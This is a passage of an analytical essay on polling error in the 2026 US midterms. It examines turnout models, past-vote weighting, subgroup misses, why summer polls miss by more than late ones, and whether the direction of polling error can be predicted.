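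The national House polls varied widely too. AtlasIntel's final poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points. The firm ranked pollsters by accuracy, using its own projection of a 13.8-point Democratic win as the benchmark. It put itself first, followed by Tufts University, Times/Siena, Change Research and RMG Research. The pollster Mitchell (2026), in *National Polls Missed a Massive Blue Wave All Cycle. Why?*, reports a final Democratic lead of 13 points, after earlier readings of 11, 9 and 12. Morris's own final poll had Democrats ahead by 12.

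Rothschild noticed that some of the firms with the largest Democratic leads came closest to the results. That would happen in any year when most polls understated Democrats, because a poll that leaned Democratic for a bad reason would also look accurate. The best firms also made errors. AtlasIntel's final poll in North Carolina had the Democratic Senate candidate, Roy Cooper, ahead by 15 points, and he won by 19.5. In *The tortured pollsters department*, the journalist Garcia (2026) admits dismissing the poll because of the firm's uneven record.

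### An electorate that looked too much like 2024

Morris blames turnout models for most of the 2026 error. In his September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the actual margin. Their 2024 votes also matched those of the 2026 electorate, which had supported Harris by about 5 points according to the Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted. Morris concludes that good samples included the right voters, but pollsters misjudged which respondents were likely to vote.

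He also checked whether each group planned to vote the way it eventually did. These are the results for his final poll, taken from October 13 to 19. Each cell shows the percentage for Democrats and then for Republicans:

| Vote in 2024 | Definite voters in Morris's poll | Voters in the Voter Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 97–2 | 97–2 |
| Trump | 9–89 | 7–91 |
| Didn't vote | 70–22 | 71–25 |

The columns are very similar. If anything, Morris found slightly too many Trump voters switching to the Democrats, though the difference is within the margin of error.

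These figures make it possible to estimate how much damage a wrong electorate could do. Suppose that 10% of 2026 voters hadn't voted in 2024 and that every group voted as in the last column. If the other 90% had supported Harris by 5 points, Democrats would win by

0.472 × 95 − 0.428 × 84 + 0.10 × 46

which is about 13.6 points. (The multipliers 95, −84 and 46 are the Democratic margins in the three groups.) Now suppose a pollster measured every group's preferences perfectly but selected likely voters who matched the 2024 result, a Trump win by 1.5 points. The shares of Harris and Trump voters become 44.3% and 45.7%, and the Democratic lead drops to about 8.3 points.

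That is a little below the final polling average of about 9. Changing the assumed 10% to 5% or 15% makes little difference, because the two leads still differ by 5 to 5.5 points. A poll that assumed the electorate would be the same as in 2024 could therefore have the whole national error of 2026 even if every respondent answered accurately.

The calculation shows that the mistake would have been big enough, but not that pollsters made it. There is some direct evidence that they did. According to Nuttycombe and Foley, pollsters published respondents' recalled 2024 vote for roughly half of the polls from September and October 2026, and on average those samples looked too Republican for a midterm.

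A pollster can end up with such a sample by using a turnout model that gives too little weight to Democratic enthusiasm, or by forcing the likely voters to match the last presidential result. Both methods produce the same set of likely voters, so researchers can't tell from the published numbers which one was responsible. They would need the raw data from many firms, like the files AAPOR collected after 2024.

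Several people had worried about this before the election. According to Rothschild, the Washington Post warned in October that polls matched to the 2024 electorate could understate Democrats if turnout collapsed among Trump voters. Political Wire's *What Might a Polling Miss Look Like?* (2026) quotes the election analyst Sean Trende, who thought pollsters might have overcorrected for their misses in 2016, 2020 and 2024 by fixing the shortage of Republicans in their samples when many of those Republicans were going to stay home.

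Overcorrection is a good explanation only if it refers to how pollsters used past-vote weights, because a poll could use those weights and still be accurate, as Morris's did. Morris and Nir still defend weighting by past vote.

False recall of 2024 votes may have added a smaller error in the same direction. Morris estimates this error at 0.8 points, and Nuttycombe and Foley estimate it at 1 to 2, which would be between a sixth and two-fifths of the national miss. Nuttycombe and Foley also argue that only a strong reluctance among Republicans to answer polls could have canceled it out.

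Nate Cohn's rule is that past-vote weights help the party that lost the last election, so the weights should have helped Democrats in 2026. The rule seems to work badly when the winner of that election has become unpopular.

Morris's test has important weaknesses. It uses his own poll, which came closer to the result than most, so it can't show that other firms also reached the right people. They may have had worse samples as well as worse turnout models. The benchmark is another survey, not an official record, and it relies on people's memory of their 2024 vote. If some former Trump voters told the Voter Poll that they had supported Harris, Harris voters made up a smaller share of the real 2026 electorate than the survey shows.

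Comparing past votes also cannot detect missing party-switchers. If Trump voters who had moved to the Democrats were less likely to take polls, weighting could restore the right number of Trump voters but still leave too few switchers among them. Morris acknowledges this, and his check on how each group planned to vote makes the problem less likely, but the check depends on a fairly small number of people. If 9% of 400 Trump voters support Democrats, that is 36 people, and the margin of error on the 9% is about 3 points before allowing for weighting.

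### Willingness to answer and the voters polls got wrong

Keeter reports that Democrats were more interested in the 2026 election than Republicans, more likely to vote and more likely to take preelection surveys. This suggests that the 2026 error was not simply the reverse of the 2020 error, which would have required Democrats to be less willing than Republicans to answer polls.

On its own, this eagerness to answer would have made the polls overstate support for Democrats. Pollsters must therefore have overcorrected for the extra Democrats in their samples or made another error that outweighed them. This fits the turnout explanation well, since many of the Democrats eager to talk to pollsters were also eager to vote.

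Kellner has a different explanation, which is that polls misjudged particular groups. He compares preelection polls with a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters:

| Group | Democratic lead in polls | Democratic lead among voters |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | About 20 | 41 |
| Black | About 65 | 80 |
| Asian | About 20 | 30 |

Kellner attributes about half of the national error to young voters and most of the rest to minorities. The arithmetic is plausible. If people under 30 cast 12% of the votes, a 21-point error in their margin adds 2.5 points to the national error. If Black voters are 11% of the electorate and Asian voters 4%, the errors in their margins add about 2 more. But Kellner counts some people twice, because a young Black voter belongs to two of his groups. The polling figure for young voters also comes only from firms that published results by age.

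Wrong turnout assumptions could also produce gaps like these. Suppose a poll includes 60 young Democrats and 40 young Republicans, for a Democratic lead of 20 points. If all the Democrats vote but only 25 of the Republicans do, the lead among actual voters is 41 points, the same as in the Times analysis. That would be a huge difference in turnout, so it seems likely that polls also had the wrong mix of young people or that some young people changed their minds. Kellner thinks AtlasIntel had a better sample of people under 30 because it recruits respondents online at random instead of building a panel.

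The pattern across states gives Kellner's argument about minorities more support. The polls were especially bad in Texas, which has a large Hispanic population, and in the Carolinas, which have large Black populations. Georgia, which Kellner doesn't discuss, also has many Black voters and had errors of 8 and 9 points. In Stevenson's six races, the Times, AtlasIntel and YouGov all had their largest error in Texas. AtlasIntel overstated Democrats by an average of 1.6 points in the other five states, so a turnout model that was too favorable to Republicans everywhere can't explain its miss in Texas. The Crystal Ball had also found that polls in New Jersey in 2025 underestimated the Democratic advantage in minority communities.

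Even so, the states with the largest errors don't settle the dispute between Kellner and Morris. Trump gained many young and nonwhite voters in 2024, some of whom rarely vote. Draeger notes that Trump won 46% of Latinos nationally in 2024, while Ciattarelli won 31% of those in New Jersey a year later. New Jersey is more Democratic than the country, so not all of that difference is a decline. Polls built around the 2024 electorate would be least accurate in places like Texas if many of Trump's new supporters stayed home in 2026, but also if those voters had switched parties and pollsters couldn't reach the ones who switched.

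False recall would have a similar effect. Nuttycombe and Foley found that the people who no longer reported voting for Trump were mostly younger, nonwhite, disaffected and less regular voters. These are the same groups that Kellner says the polls got wrong.

The evidence best supports turnout assumptions as the main cause of the national error, because they can account for its full size and are consistent with Democrats' greater willingness to answer polls. They are less convincing as a complete explanation for the misses of about 9 points in Texas, Georgia and North Carolina. Voter files will eventually show who in each poll's sample voted, which could settle how much of the error came from choosing the wrong likely voters. The files won't show how those people voted, so it will be harder to establish whether pollsters missed the Trump voters who switched parties.

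## Why summer polls miss by more than late ones

In late July 2026, Democrats led the polls for the national House vote by about 5 points. Their polling lead grew to about 9 by the end of the campaign, and they won by nearly 14. A poll measures how people would vote on the day they answer, so some of the 9-point gap between the July polls and the result may come from voters who later changed their minds, not from polling error.

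The gap between an early poll and the result always has two parts:

poll − result = (poll − opinion that day) + (opinion that day − result)

"Opinion" here means the margin an election held on the day of the poll would have produced. The left-hand bracket is polling error, and the right-hand bracket is the later change in opinion, which is positive when voters move toward Republicans.

Suppose an August poll has the Democrat ahead by 6 points when voters actually prefer her by 4, and she loses by 1 in November. The poll overstated her final margin by 7 points, but only 2 of those points are polling error. The other 5 come from voters moving toward the Republican after the poll. If her lead had instead grown by 2 points, the polling error and the movement would have canceled, and the poll would have matched the result.

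Nobody can observe the two parts separately, because August has no vote count to check the polls against. Analysts can instead compare early polls with the final ones:

early poll − result = (early poll − final poll) + (final poll − result)

This equation is also exact and uses only published numbers. But polls can move when opinion doesn't, for example because pollsters change their methods, so movement in the polls is only a rough guide to changes in voters' opinions.

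### What is different about summer

Summer polling averages often contain few polls. FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, publishes a figure for a House or Senate race once it has three polls from at least two pollsters. It estimates that some firms lean as much as 6 or 7 points toward one party. In a simple average of three polls, one poll from such a firm moves the result by 2 points or more. FiftyPlusOne tries to estimate and subtract each firm's lean, but it has less data for doing so early in the campaign.

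Campaigns and their allies may also supply many of the early polls. FiftyPlusOne gives partisan polls less weight and moves them one point toward the sponsor's opponent. But these polls don't always distort an average. Republican-affiliated firms dominated the polling of some Senate races in 2026, but Scher (2026), in *Will Republican Pollsters Try to Skew the Final Averages?*, found a week before the election that they hadn't skewed the averages.

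Pollsters usually switch from registered voters to likely voters in the fall, which can also look like a change in opinion. In the Economist/YouGov poll of September 2026, the Democratic lead was 7 points larger among likely voters than among registered voters, so a firm that switched that week would have shown the lead growing by 7 points even if nobody had changed their mind.

Undecided voters can move the margin without anyone switching sides. In a Republican state, most of them may end up choosing the Republican, and in a Democratic state, the Democrat. Voters may need time to get to know a new nominee, even if they nearly always vote for that nominee's party.

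A late shift among undecided voters counts as polling error only if they would have voted the same way in August. The Washington Examiner's *How Republicans could sweep the Senate*, about the 2024 campaign, quotes pollsters who found that more than 60% of undecided Senate voters in Ohio and Pennsylvania leaned Republican. One of these voters said he would end up voting for the Republican because Trump would want him to. If he would have done so on the day of the interview, the poll missed a Republican vote. If he was still undecided, the poll was right and his opinion changed later. If 10% of voters are undecided, a 60–40 split among them moves the margin by only 2 points, so it could explain a modest summer miss but not a large one.

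In lopsided races, undecided voters widen the lead when they make up their minds, even if they split in the same proportion as everyone else. This may have contributed to the misses in Texas in 2014, when the Republican won the governor's race by 20 points. Texas Politics Project's *A look at Spring Polling vs. Fall Voting in Texas* lists four polls of registered voters from April to July that had him ahead by 14, 12, 8 and 17 points, for signed errors of +6, +8, +12 and +3. A proportional split can't explain all of this, because turning a 12-point lead into a 20-point win that way would require 40% of voters to be undecided.

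Campaign events can change opinion too, though often less than people expect. In 2024, according to AAPOR, polls moved only slightly after Biden's poor debate, his withdrawal and the assassination attempts on Trump. Some movement in the polls doesn't reflect a change in opinion. After the first debate of 2012, for example, the polls swung mostly because different people were answering them.

Summer polls sometimes miss because a candidate is later replaced. Before Biden withdrew in July 2024, most polls matched him against Trump. In Maine, summer polls of the 2026 Senate race included a Democrat, Graham Platner, who seemed about to leave the race when FiftyPlusOne published its averages. When a candidate is replaced, the gap between earlier polls and the result includes any difference in support between the original candidate and the replacement, which is neither polling error nor voters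 changing their minds.

### How accuracy changes as the election approaches

Jennings and Wlezien's international study, which found no long-term decline in poll accuracy, also followed polls over the last 200 days of each campaign. *Maybe Election Polls Aren't Broken After All* reports that the average error on a party's share was about 4 points 200 days before the election, 3 at 50 days and 2 on the eve of the vote. The pattern was much the same across years and countries.

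For the 2026 midterms, 200 days before the election was April 17 and 50 days before was September 14. On this curve, the polling error falls by one point over the five months between those dates, then by another point in the last seven weeks. These are errors on one party's share, so errors on the margin in an American race could be up to twice as large.

The curve also gives a rough idea of how much opinion changes. Suppose polls measure current opinion equally well all year, with a typical error of 2 points, and that this error is unrelated to what voters do later. The squares of the two parts then add up to the square of the total, so the typical later change is

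√(4² − 2²) ≈ 3.5 points from 200 days out

√(3² − 2²) ≈ 2.2 points from 50 days out

Later changes in opinion therefore matter much more than polling error in April, but only about as much by mid-September. If early polls are also worse at measuring current opinion, which seems likely, these figures overstate how much opinion changes.

Very late in a campaign, interviewing people a few days later may not reduce polling error at all. The average error AAPOR found for 2024 was almost the same for polls from the last three days as for polls from the last two weeks, and the polls had barely moved since the start of October.

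Quantus' *When Do Midterm Polls Start to Tell the Truth?* made a similar comparison for the generic ballot in the midterms of 2014, 2018 and 2022. These are its average absolute errors on the margin:

| Date | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Early August | 4.1 |
| September 1 | 3.0 |
| Mid-September | 3.1 |
| October 1 | 3.7 |
| October 15 | 2.3 |
| Final week | 1.9 |

The polls became more accurate during August, less accurate by October 1, and then quickly more accurate again. With only three elections, one unusual swing can cause a temporary increase in error like that. In 2014, the average briefly moved toward Democrats around the start of October, although Republicans went on to win easily.

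The average also hides how different the three elections were. Splitting each August miss into later movement in the polls and the error that remained in the final week gives this:

| Midterm | Lead around August 7 | Final-week lead | Result | August miss | Later movement in polls | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −2.0 | −2.1 | −5.7 | +3.7 | +0.1 | +3.6 |
| 2018 | +4.8 | +6.8 | +8.6 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
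| 2022 | +2.0 | −2.3 | −2.8 | +4.8 | +4.3 | +0.5 |

The August misses were all about 4 or 5 points, but for different reasons. In 2014, the final polls were hardly closer to the result than the August ones, so most of the miss was probably polling error. In 2022, nearly all of the miss disappeared before the election, which suggests that voters moved or that pollsters switched to polling likely voters. In 2018, about half of it disappeared.

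Quantus concludes that a lasting lead of 6 points or more is meaningful even in August, while a lead under 3 points is close to a toss-up. This is sensible advice, but the evidence for the higher threshold comes from a single election, 2018, the only one in which either party had a large lead. Even that lead was below 6 points in early August and reached nearly 9 by September 1.

### Which way midterm polls usually move

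In all three of these midterms, the president's party did worse than the August polls showed. Those polls overstated Democrats in 2014 and 2022, when a Democrat was president, and understated them in 2018, when a Republican was.

FiftyPlusOne describes the same tendency over a longer period, with the party out of the White House typically gaining a few points on the generic ballot between summer and November. According to Hot Air's *It's not normal for the president's party to gain in midterm polls* (2022), polls have rarely moved toward the president's party late in a midterm campaign, and when they did, that party had an unusually good election. Still, polls have moved in both directions after August.

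Turnout probably explains part of the larger error in summer polls. The party out of power often has the more eager voters in midterms, so its lead should grow when pollsters switch to likely voters, even if opinion hasn't changed. The direction of this error therefore depends on the president's party, so it is risky to look for a lean toward Democrats by combining midterms under presidents of different parties.

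### Ruffini's case against summer Senate polls

In August 2026, when Democrats were doing well in Senate polls, the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini published an analysis of the previous four election cycles, arguing that Senate polls are always worse in the summer. *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?* (Morris 2026) reports that Ruffini's chart showed polls from 2018 to 2024 had overstated Democratic Senate candidates by about 6 points, and that about 70% of August polls had missed in that direction.

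Talking Points Memo's *From the Annals of Polling, Part 2*, by the site's founder Josh Marshall, reports that the error was largest in the months furthest from the election. By Election Day, it had fallen to +2.6 points in presidential years and to about a third of a point in midterms, where it was smaller to begin with.

Marshall warned that he wasn't certain which of these numbers covered all four cycles. The presidential figure looks low beside AAPOR's figures of +6.0 for Senate and governor polls in 2020 and +2.4 for Senate polls in 2024. Whichever figures are right, more than half of the 6-point summer gap had disappeared by Election Day.

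Ruffini said little about the cause, so Marshall offered two guesses. Democrats may be more willing to answer polls because they are more engaged and more trusting, and pollsters may apply stricter likely-voter screens as the election approaches. Unequal willingness to answer could explain why the polls leaned toward Democrats, but not why the lean shrank, unless Republicans became easier to reach in the fall. Likely-voter screens could explain why it shrank in years when the screens favored Republicans, but Marshall noted that in 2026 they seemed to favor Democrats.

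A summer lead in a Senate race can disappear for more than one reason. In Maine in 2020, the reason appears to have been polling error. Ellis Insight counted 14 polls by eight pollsters between February and late October, and the Republican senator, Susan Collins, trailed in every one, by just under 5 points on average. She won by almost 9. It is far more likely that the polls had been wrong for months than that voters swung by about 14 points in the last days of the campaign.

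In 2022, on the other hand, much of the change came before the final polls. The Washington Examiner's *Blue mirage?* reported that summer that Democrats led the Senate polls in Wisconsin, North Carolina and Ohio, and warned that all three leads would disappear if the polls were as wrong as in 2020. Republicans won all three races, but a repeat of the 2020 error probably wasn't the reason, since the final Senate polls of 2022 slightly overstated Republicans on average.

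In the 2024 Senate races, about half of the early polling miss seems to have remained in the final polls. Earlier in the campaign, averages reported by Good Morning America had the Democrats ahead by 6 points in Pennsylvania, about 5 in Wisconsin and 9 in Nevada. The Pennsylvania Democrat lost by 0.2 points, and the other two won by 0.9 and 1.7. These polls had overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 5.9 points, almost exactly Ruffini's figure. Beets (2025) found that Republicans beat the final averages from the polling site FiveThirtyEight by a mean of 2.8 points in that year's Senate races. The comparison is loose because Beets covered more than these three races.

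### Error, movement and the choice of years

Morris accepted that Ruffini's chart was accurate but disagreed about what it implied for 2026. In two of its four cycles, 2020 and 2024, samples contained too many Democrats and opinion also moved toward Republicans in the final months. The chart combines these two effects. Morris wrote that early polls are "wrong" only if people treat them as forecasts instead of measurements of opinion at the time.

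Morris's argument matters because the two causes call for different corrections. If the summer polls of 2024 included too many Democrats, and pollsters still have that problem, subtracting something from a Democratic lead makes sense. If voters moved toward Republicans because of the 2024 campaign, there is no particular reason to expect the same shift under a different president.

For each competitive Senate race going back to 1998, Morris also averaged the polls from the 45 days up to August 31 and compared them with the November result. August polls overstated Democrats by 7 points in 2014 and by nearly 6 in 2016, but they overstated Republicans by about 2.5 points in 2002. In the four cycles before 2014, they understated Democrats by 2 points on average. Someone who made Ruffini's chart in the summer of 2014 would have concluded that summer polls were too favorable to Republicans.

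The 70% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because August polls share errors, and any change in voters' preferences between August and November shifts their misses in the same direction. If voters move 4 points toward Republicans in October, nearly every August poll will look too Democratic.

Statisticians have tried to separate polling error from changes in opinion more formally. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* uses a hidden Markov model, in which opinion changes from day to day but is observed directly only in the election result. Each poll is a noisy and possibly biased measurement of opinion on its day. In a simple version of the model, if the August polls are 7 points more Democratic than the result and the final polls are still 3 points too Democratic, then 3 of the 7 points count as bias and the other 4 as a change in opinion.

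This method's estimates stay about the same whether they are based on polls from the last 10 days or the last 100, while estimates from other models change a lot. The method still needs an assumption about how bias behaves over time. If the simple version assumes a constant bias, and Democrats are unusually willing to answer polls in August but not in October, the change in who responds will look like a change in voters' preferences.

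### The summer of 2026

The 2026 midterms tested Ruffini's expectation soon after he published it. The polls moved toward Democrats in the fall, not toward Republicans as the pattern of the previous four cycles implied, and Democrats then beat the final polls.

Democrats had been gaining for much of the year. The Argument's *have these people never seen a midterm* noted in the spring that their lead was growing month by month. Then it shrank. Washington Examiner's *Democrats see dip in generic ballot polling* (2026) reports that the RealClear average fell from 7.4 points on June 1 to 4.7 on July 22. Quantus put the lead at 6 to 7 points on August 11. The table compares these figures with a final average of 9 and a result of 14, both rounded:

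| Date | Democratic lead | Miss | Later movement in polls | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 7.4 | −6.6 | −1.6 | −5 |
| July 22 | 4.7 | −9.3 | −4.3 | −5 |
| August 11 | About 6.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −5 |

In 2026, the summer polls missed by more than the late ones, as usual, but they understated Democrats. The August miss was nearly twice the average for the previous three midterms. This was also the fourth midterm in a row in which the president's party did worse than its August polls. The figures come from different websites, whose averages can easily differ by a point, so the shifts are approximate.

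The July polls were further from the result than the June polls, so accuracy didn't improve steadily as the election approached. Republicans took the July figures as a sign of momentum. A spokesman for the party's House campaign committee told the Washington Examiner that the race was tightening even though pollsters had been "undercounting Republicans for a decade". The final polls understated Democrats, and the July polls may have done so too.

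Some of the July dip was probably noise. Democrats' lead in individual polls that month ranged from 3 points (Morning Consult and Washington Post/Ipsos) to 11 points (Emerson College). The RealClear average rose from 4.7 to 5.2 in about a day, after the Emerson poll and a Fox News poll with a 7-point lead came out. Emerson came closest of these firms to the final result, but it had the largest average error of the five pollsters Stevenson compared in that fall's close Senate races, so a July poll may land near the November result just by luck.

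Polls of individual races pointed to a slightly larger Democratic lead than the generic ballot did. In early summer, FiftyPlusOne took its polling averages for 16 Senate and 9 House races and subtracted each place's usual partisan lean. For example, Texas normally votes about 12 points more Republican than the country, so a roughly tied race there implies a national Democratic lead of about 12 or 13 points. Overall, the Senate polls implied a lead of 8.1 points and the House polls 6.2, compared with about 6 on the generic ballot. Even the Senate figure was nearly 6 points below the result.

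FiftyPlusOne also estimated what would happen if the election were held that day. Its median estimate was 226 Democratic House seats, and it gave the party an even chance of winning the Senate. Democrats won about 260 House seats and 56 in the Senate. The gaps aren't entirely errors in the estimate, since FiftyPlusOne said the estimate didn't account for changes before November.

In Texas, most of the summer polling miss remained in the final polls. In FiftyPlusOne's summer average, the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, was within about a point of his Republican opponent. He led by 2.6 points in the final RealClear average and won by 12.1. The polls had moved toward him by at most about 4 points since summer, and the final average still understated his margin by 9.5 points.

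Talking Points Memo's *Josh Goes Back to the Big Senate Data Dive* points out that by October, when Ruffini returned to the subject, the polls had become worse for Republicans instead of improving as expected. Ruffini now emphasized a different part of his data, which showed that although the average midterm error almost disappeared by Election Day, Republicans tended to beat their polls in Republican states and Democrats in Democratic states, with Republicans coming out slightly ahead overall. The tendency was strongest in Republican states with many white voters who hadn't been to college, so Marshall expected any such effect to be larger in Iowa and Ohio than in Texas. Newsradio WGAN's *Are Senate Polls Misleading?* (2026) described Ruffini as still questioning, two weeks before the election, whether polls exaggerated Democrats' chances in traditionally Republican seats.

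Democrats won the Senate races in all three states. Republicans did worse than their polls in both Iowa and Texas, though by less in Iowa, as Marshall's reading of the data suggested. Undecided voters may have returned to the Republican Party in some of these states, but if so, a polling error in the opposite direction was large enough to hide it.

It is hard to say how much of the Democratic gain between July and November was a real change in opinion. Some of the gain may reflect the switch to likely voters, who were more Democratic than registered voters that year. On the generic ballot, the error in the final polls was at least as large as the movement since July, even measured from that month's low point. If the July polls already had the same 5-point error, Democrats were really ahead by about 10 points then, and opinion moved by only about 4 points afterward.

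## Whether the direction of the next error can be predicted

Polls overstated support for Democrats in 2024 and understated it in 2026. Anyone correcting the 2028 polls for past errors has to decide which of these errors to expect again, if either.

### Three simple rules

The simplest rule is to predict no partisan error. A second is to predict that the last election's error will repeat, and a third is to predict the same error as in the last election of the same type, midterm or presidential. The table shows how far off each rule would have been, using AAPOR's average errors for all offices through 2024 and Morris's figure for 2026.

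| Election | Signed error | Expecting none | Expecting the last error | Expecting the last error of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | |
| 2020 | +4.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | +2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Average, 2018–2026 | | 2.3 | 4.4 | |
| Average, 2020–2026 | | 2.85 | 4.8 | 1.75 |

Predicting that the last error would repeat was much less accurate than predicting no error. That method always used a presidential election to predict a midterm, or a midterm to predict a presidential election, and polls for the two had very different errors in these years. Predicting that the last error would reverse wouldn't have worked either. It would have missed by 3.0 points on average.

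The third rule did best, but nearly all of its advantage over expecting no error comes from 2020 and 2024, when Trump was running again. In 2026 it improved on expecting no error by only 0.6 points. It got the direction right that year only because AAPOR's figure for 2022 is slightly negative. With Silver Bulletin's small positive figure, it would have gotten the direction wrong.

The third rule also rests on only four elections, and nobody would have thought of it without first seeing that midterm errors were small. Over the longer record of AAPOR's state presidential polls, from 2000 to 2024, predicting that the previous presidential error will repeat misses by 2.2 points on average, the same as predicting no error. In national polls it misses by 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for predicting no error.

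The 2026 figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Morris averages over races and AAPOR averages over individual polls. This probably doesn't affect the ranking of the three rules, which would be the same if AAPOR's method gave any figure between −2 and −5 for 2026.

In August 2026, Morris tested a longer-term rule, which predicts that the next error will equal the average error of the previous four election cycles. He applied it to August polls of competitive Senate races in 14 cycles since 1998. It got the direction right in ten of them, and its prediction was off by 2.5 points on average. Random guessing would get the direction right at least that often about 9% of the time. In 2014, the rule got the direction wrong, and using it to correct the polls would have increased their error from 7 points to 9.

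Across the 14 cycles, each additional point of past error went with another 0.57 points of error in the next election. The standard error is 0.38, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.3. Morris emphasized that this range includes zero, in which case past errors would not help predict the next one. It also includes 1, the value at which errors would carry over in full. Fourteen elections are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, but they are enough to show that a correction based on past errors is unreliable. Morris found an even weaker relationship in the final polls, where the error tended to partly reverse from one cycle to the next.

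### Pollsters respond to their mistakes

After every election, pollsters learn the size and direction of their error and try to remove it before the next one. Most state pollsters began weighting by education after 2016, and many added past vote after 2020. If these corrections work, the only error left is the part pollsters failed to predict.

The error in a published poll can be written as

published error = underlying lean − correction

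The underlying lean is the error that a poll would have without the new correction. If this lean is 5 points toward Democrats in one election, pollsters might respond with a method that moves their results 5 points toward Republicans. The next polls will be right if the lean is still 5 points. If it grows to 8, they will overstate Democrats by 3 points, and if it shrinks to 2, they will understate Democrats by 3. The published error can therefore go either way, even though the samples contain too many Democrats in all three cases.

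The direction of polling error may not be predictable from who answers polls. Even if Republicans avoided pollsters for decades, published polls could still understate Democratic support half the time.

Polls may keep erring in the same direction because corrections often fail. After pollsters had spent eight years trying to improve their samples, AAPOR still found in 2024 that polls measured some groups badly, such as Republicans in heavily Republican areas. Morris cites 2018 Pew research in which even the best adjustment procedure removed only about 30% of the original bias.

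He also describes the American National Election Study, an academic survey whose 2020 response rate was 36.7%, many times higher than that of ordinary polls. After weighting, it showed Biden ahead by 11.2 points in a race he won by 4.5. The researchers found that Trump's supporters were less likely to respond, and less likely to finish if they started, even after controlling for demographics and geography. If a careful and expensive survey can't reach these voters, a cheaper poll may not be able to either, which would explain why the error persisted from 2016 to 2024 despite repeated corrections.

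In 2026, poll samples seem to have still leaned Democratic before adjustment, while the error in published polls reversed direction. *The big unknown behind Democrats' polling leads* (Pandey, Contreras and Caputo, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose surveys were reaching more Harris voters than Trump voters that October. Keeter found the same imbalance after the election, but pollsters' weights and turnout assumptions more than offset it.

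After the November 2025 elections, Morris warned Krugman that the poor results of polls weighted by past vote would have consequences for surveys in 2026. Pollsters had a year to respond, but two governors' races were weak evidence against a method that had probably helped in 2024. A pollster who dropped the method and then missed in the same direction as before would have looked foolish.

### What people predicted in 2026

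Before the midterms, some people argued that the polls would overestimate Democrats, some that they would overestimate Republicans, and some that the error could not be predicted. Getting the direction right once is weak evidence of a good method. If a good method is right three times in four and a coin toss half the time, one correct call raises the chance that someone has a good method from an initial 50% to only 60%. The reasons people gave deserve more attention, since later evidence can support or undermine them.

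Many Republicans expected the polls to understate their support again. In August, Arama (2026) suggested in *Polling in Senate Battleground Races Not Looking Good for GOP* that historical trends pointed to better Republican results than the Senate polls showed. Elliott (2026) reported in *Polls Point to a Blue Wave. Here's Why Republicans Say They're Wrong* that by late October the claim that polls were undercounting Republican voters had become a standard talking point.

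The prediction was wrong but based on reasonable evidence. Polls had overstated Democrats in three straight presidential elections, and Democrats were answering polls more readily than Republicans. Matthew Tyler, a political scientist quoted by Pandey and colleagues, warned that weighting might not fix this, because the Republicans who answer polls could be more open to voting for a Democrat than those who don't. Morris's final poll showed at most a slight problem of this kind, far too small to outweigh the turnout problem.

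The weaker step in the argument was inferring what published polls show from who answers them, since pollsters had already changed their methods to deal with the shortage of Republican respondents. Another correction would have counted the same problem twice. Someone who subtracted the 2024 error of 2.7 points from the Democrats' final national polling lead of about 9 would have expected them to win by about 6 and missed by nearly 8 points instead of 5.

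Some Republicans also hoped for a repeat of 2022, which was a poor precedent for a large polling miss because the average poll that year had almost no partisan error. Political Wire's *Republicans’ Last Hope for 2026 Is a Polling Miss* (2026) quotes Politico's description of 2022 as a year when polls had projected a heavy Democratic defeat that never came, but pundits' expectations of a Republican wave were further off than the polls.

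Brookings argued the opposite in a September commentary. It said that polls had been fairly accurate in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, so the overstatements in presidential years were no reason to discount the Democrats' lead. This was good advice, and it rested on more relevant elections than the Republican argument did. But two midterms with accurate polls were weak evidence that polls would be accurate in a third, and the polls in the third were inaccurate.

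The same commentary predicted that Democrats would gain 25 to 30 House seats, more than most forecasters expected but well below the actual gain of about 45. It said Democrats had a turnout advantage because the party was growing stronger among college graduates and an unpopular president's supporters were unenthusiastic. Brookings gave these as reasons Democrats would win and did not claim that pollsters would underestimate the party, but both reasons fit the best explanation of the polling error.

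Morris's position changed over the campaign. In August he argued against correcting the polls in either direction, because nobody could know the direction of the error in advance. Pollsters he spoke to worried that their samples had become too progressive, so he checked his own. Liberals made up 34.4% of his first three surveys and 33.8% of his latest three, a difference easily explained by chance. This ruled out a growing leftward lean in his poll, but the comparison could have missed a lean that was there from the start.

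In September, Morris (2026) argued in *The blue wave is getting bigger* that the polls might be understating Democrats. He estimated that false recall of past votes could be reducing their lead by up to one point. He also noted that Democrats led by 11 points among likely voters when YouGov named the candidates in each district, compared with 8 in another YouGov survey that asked only about parties. The November results fit this second argument fairly well, since polls of individual House races had smaller errors than generic-ballot polls.

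By October, Morris (2026), in *The case for and against the polls*, thought there was a good case for an error in either direction, so his September argument shouldn't be treated as a firm prediction. After the election, he wrote that he hadn't expected to be "quite this right", but he attributed most of the miss to turnout models. His September argument was plausible and was right about the direction, but by his own estimate it accounted for only about a fifth of the 5-point national error.

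Morris (2026) had come closer to the main cause in July. *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* pooled his surveys since January and found that the people most likely to vote were more Democratic than everyone else, the reverse of the usual pattern. This finding could predict a polling error only if pollsters ignored it and kept using old turnout models.

Nuttycombe and Foley made a more definite prediction, that false recall would cause an understatement of 1 to 2 points. They had also noticed that many samples looked too conservative for a midterm electorate. They got the direction right, and later evidence supports their reason, but the total error was larger than they predicted. The election can't confirm their estimate for recall alone, because turnout errors could have produced the same understatement.

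A prediction based on undecided voters came closer to the full size of the miss. In Talking Points Memo's *Why Current Polling Averages May, in Fact, Understate Democratic Support*, the economist Robert Frank assumed that 8% of likely voters were undecided. He reasoned that they might split evenly in a normal year, but might now split six to two for Democrats because nearly all of them disapproved of Trump and were surrounded by friends and relatives who did too. That would move the margin by 4 points.

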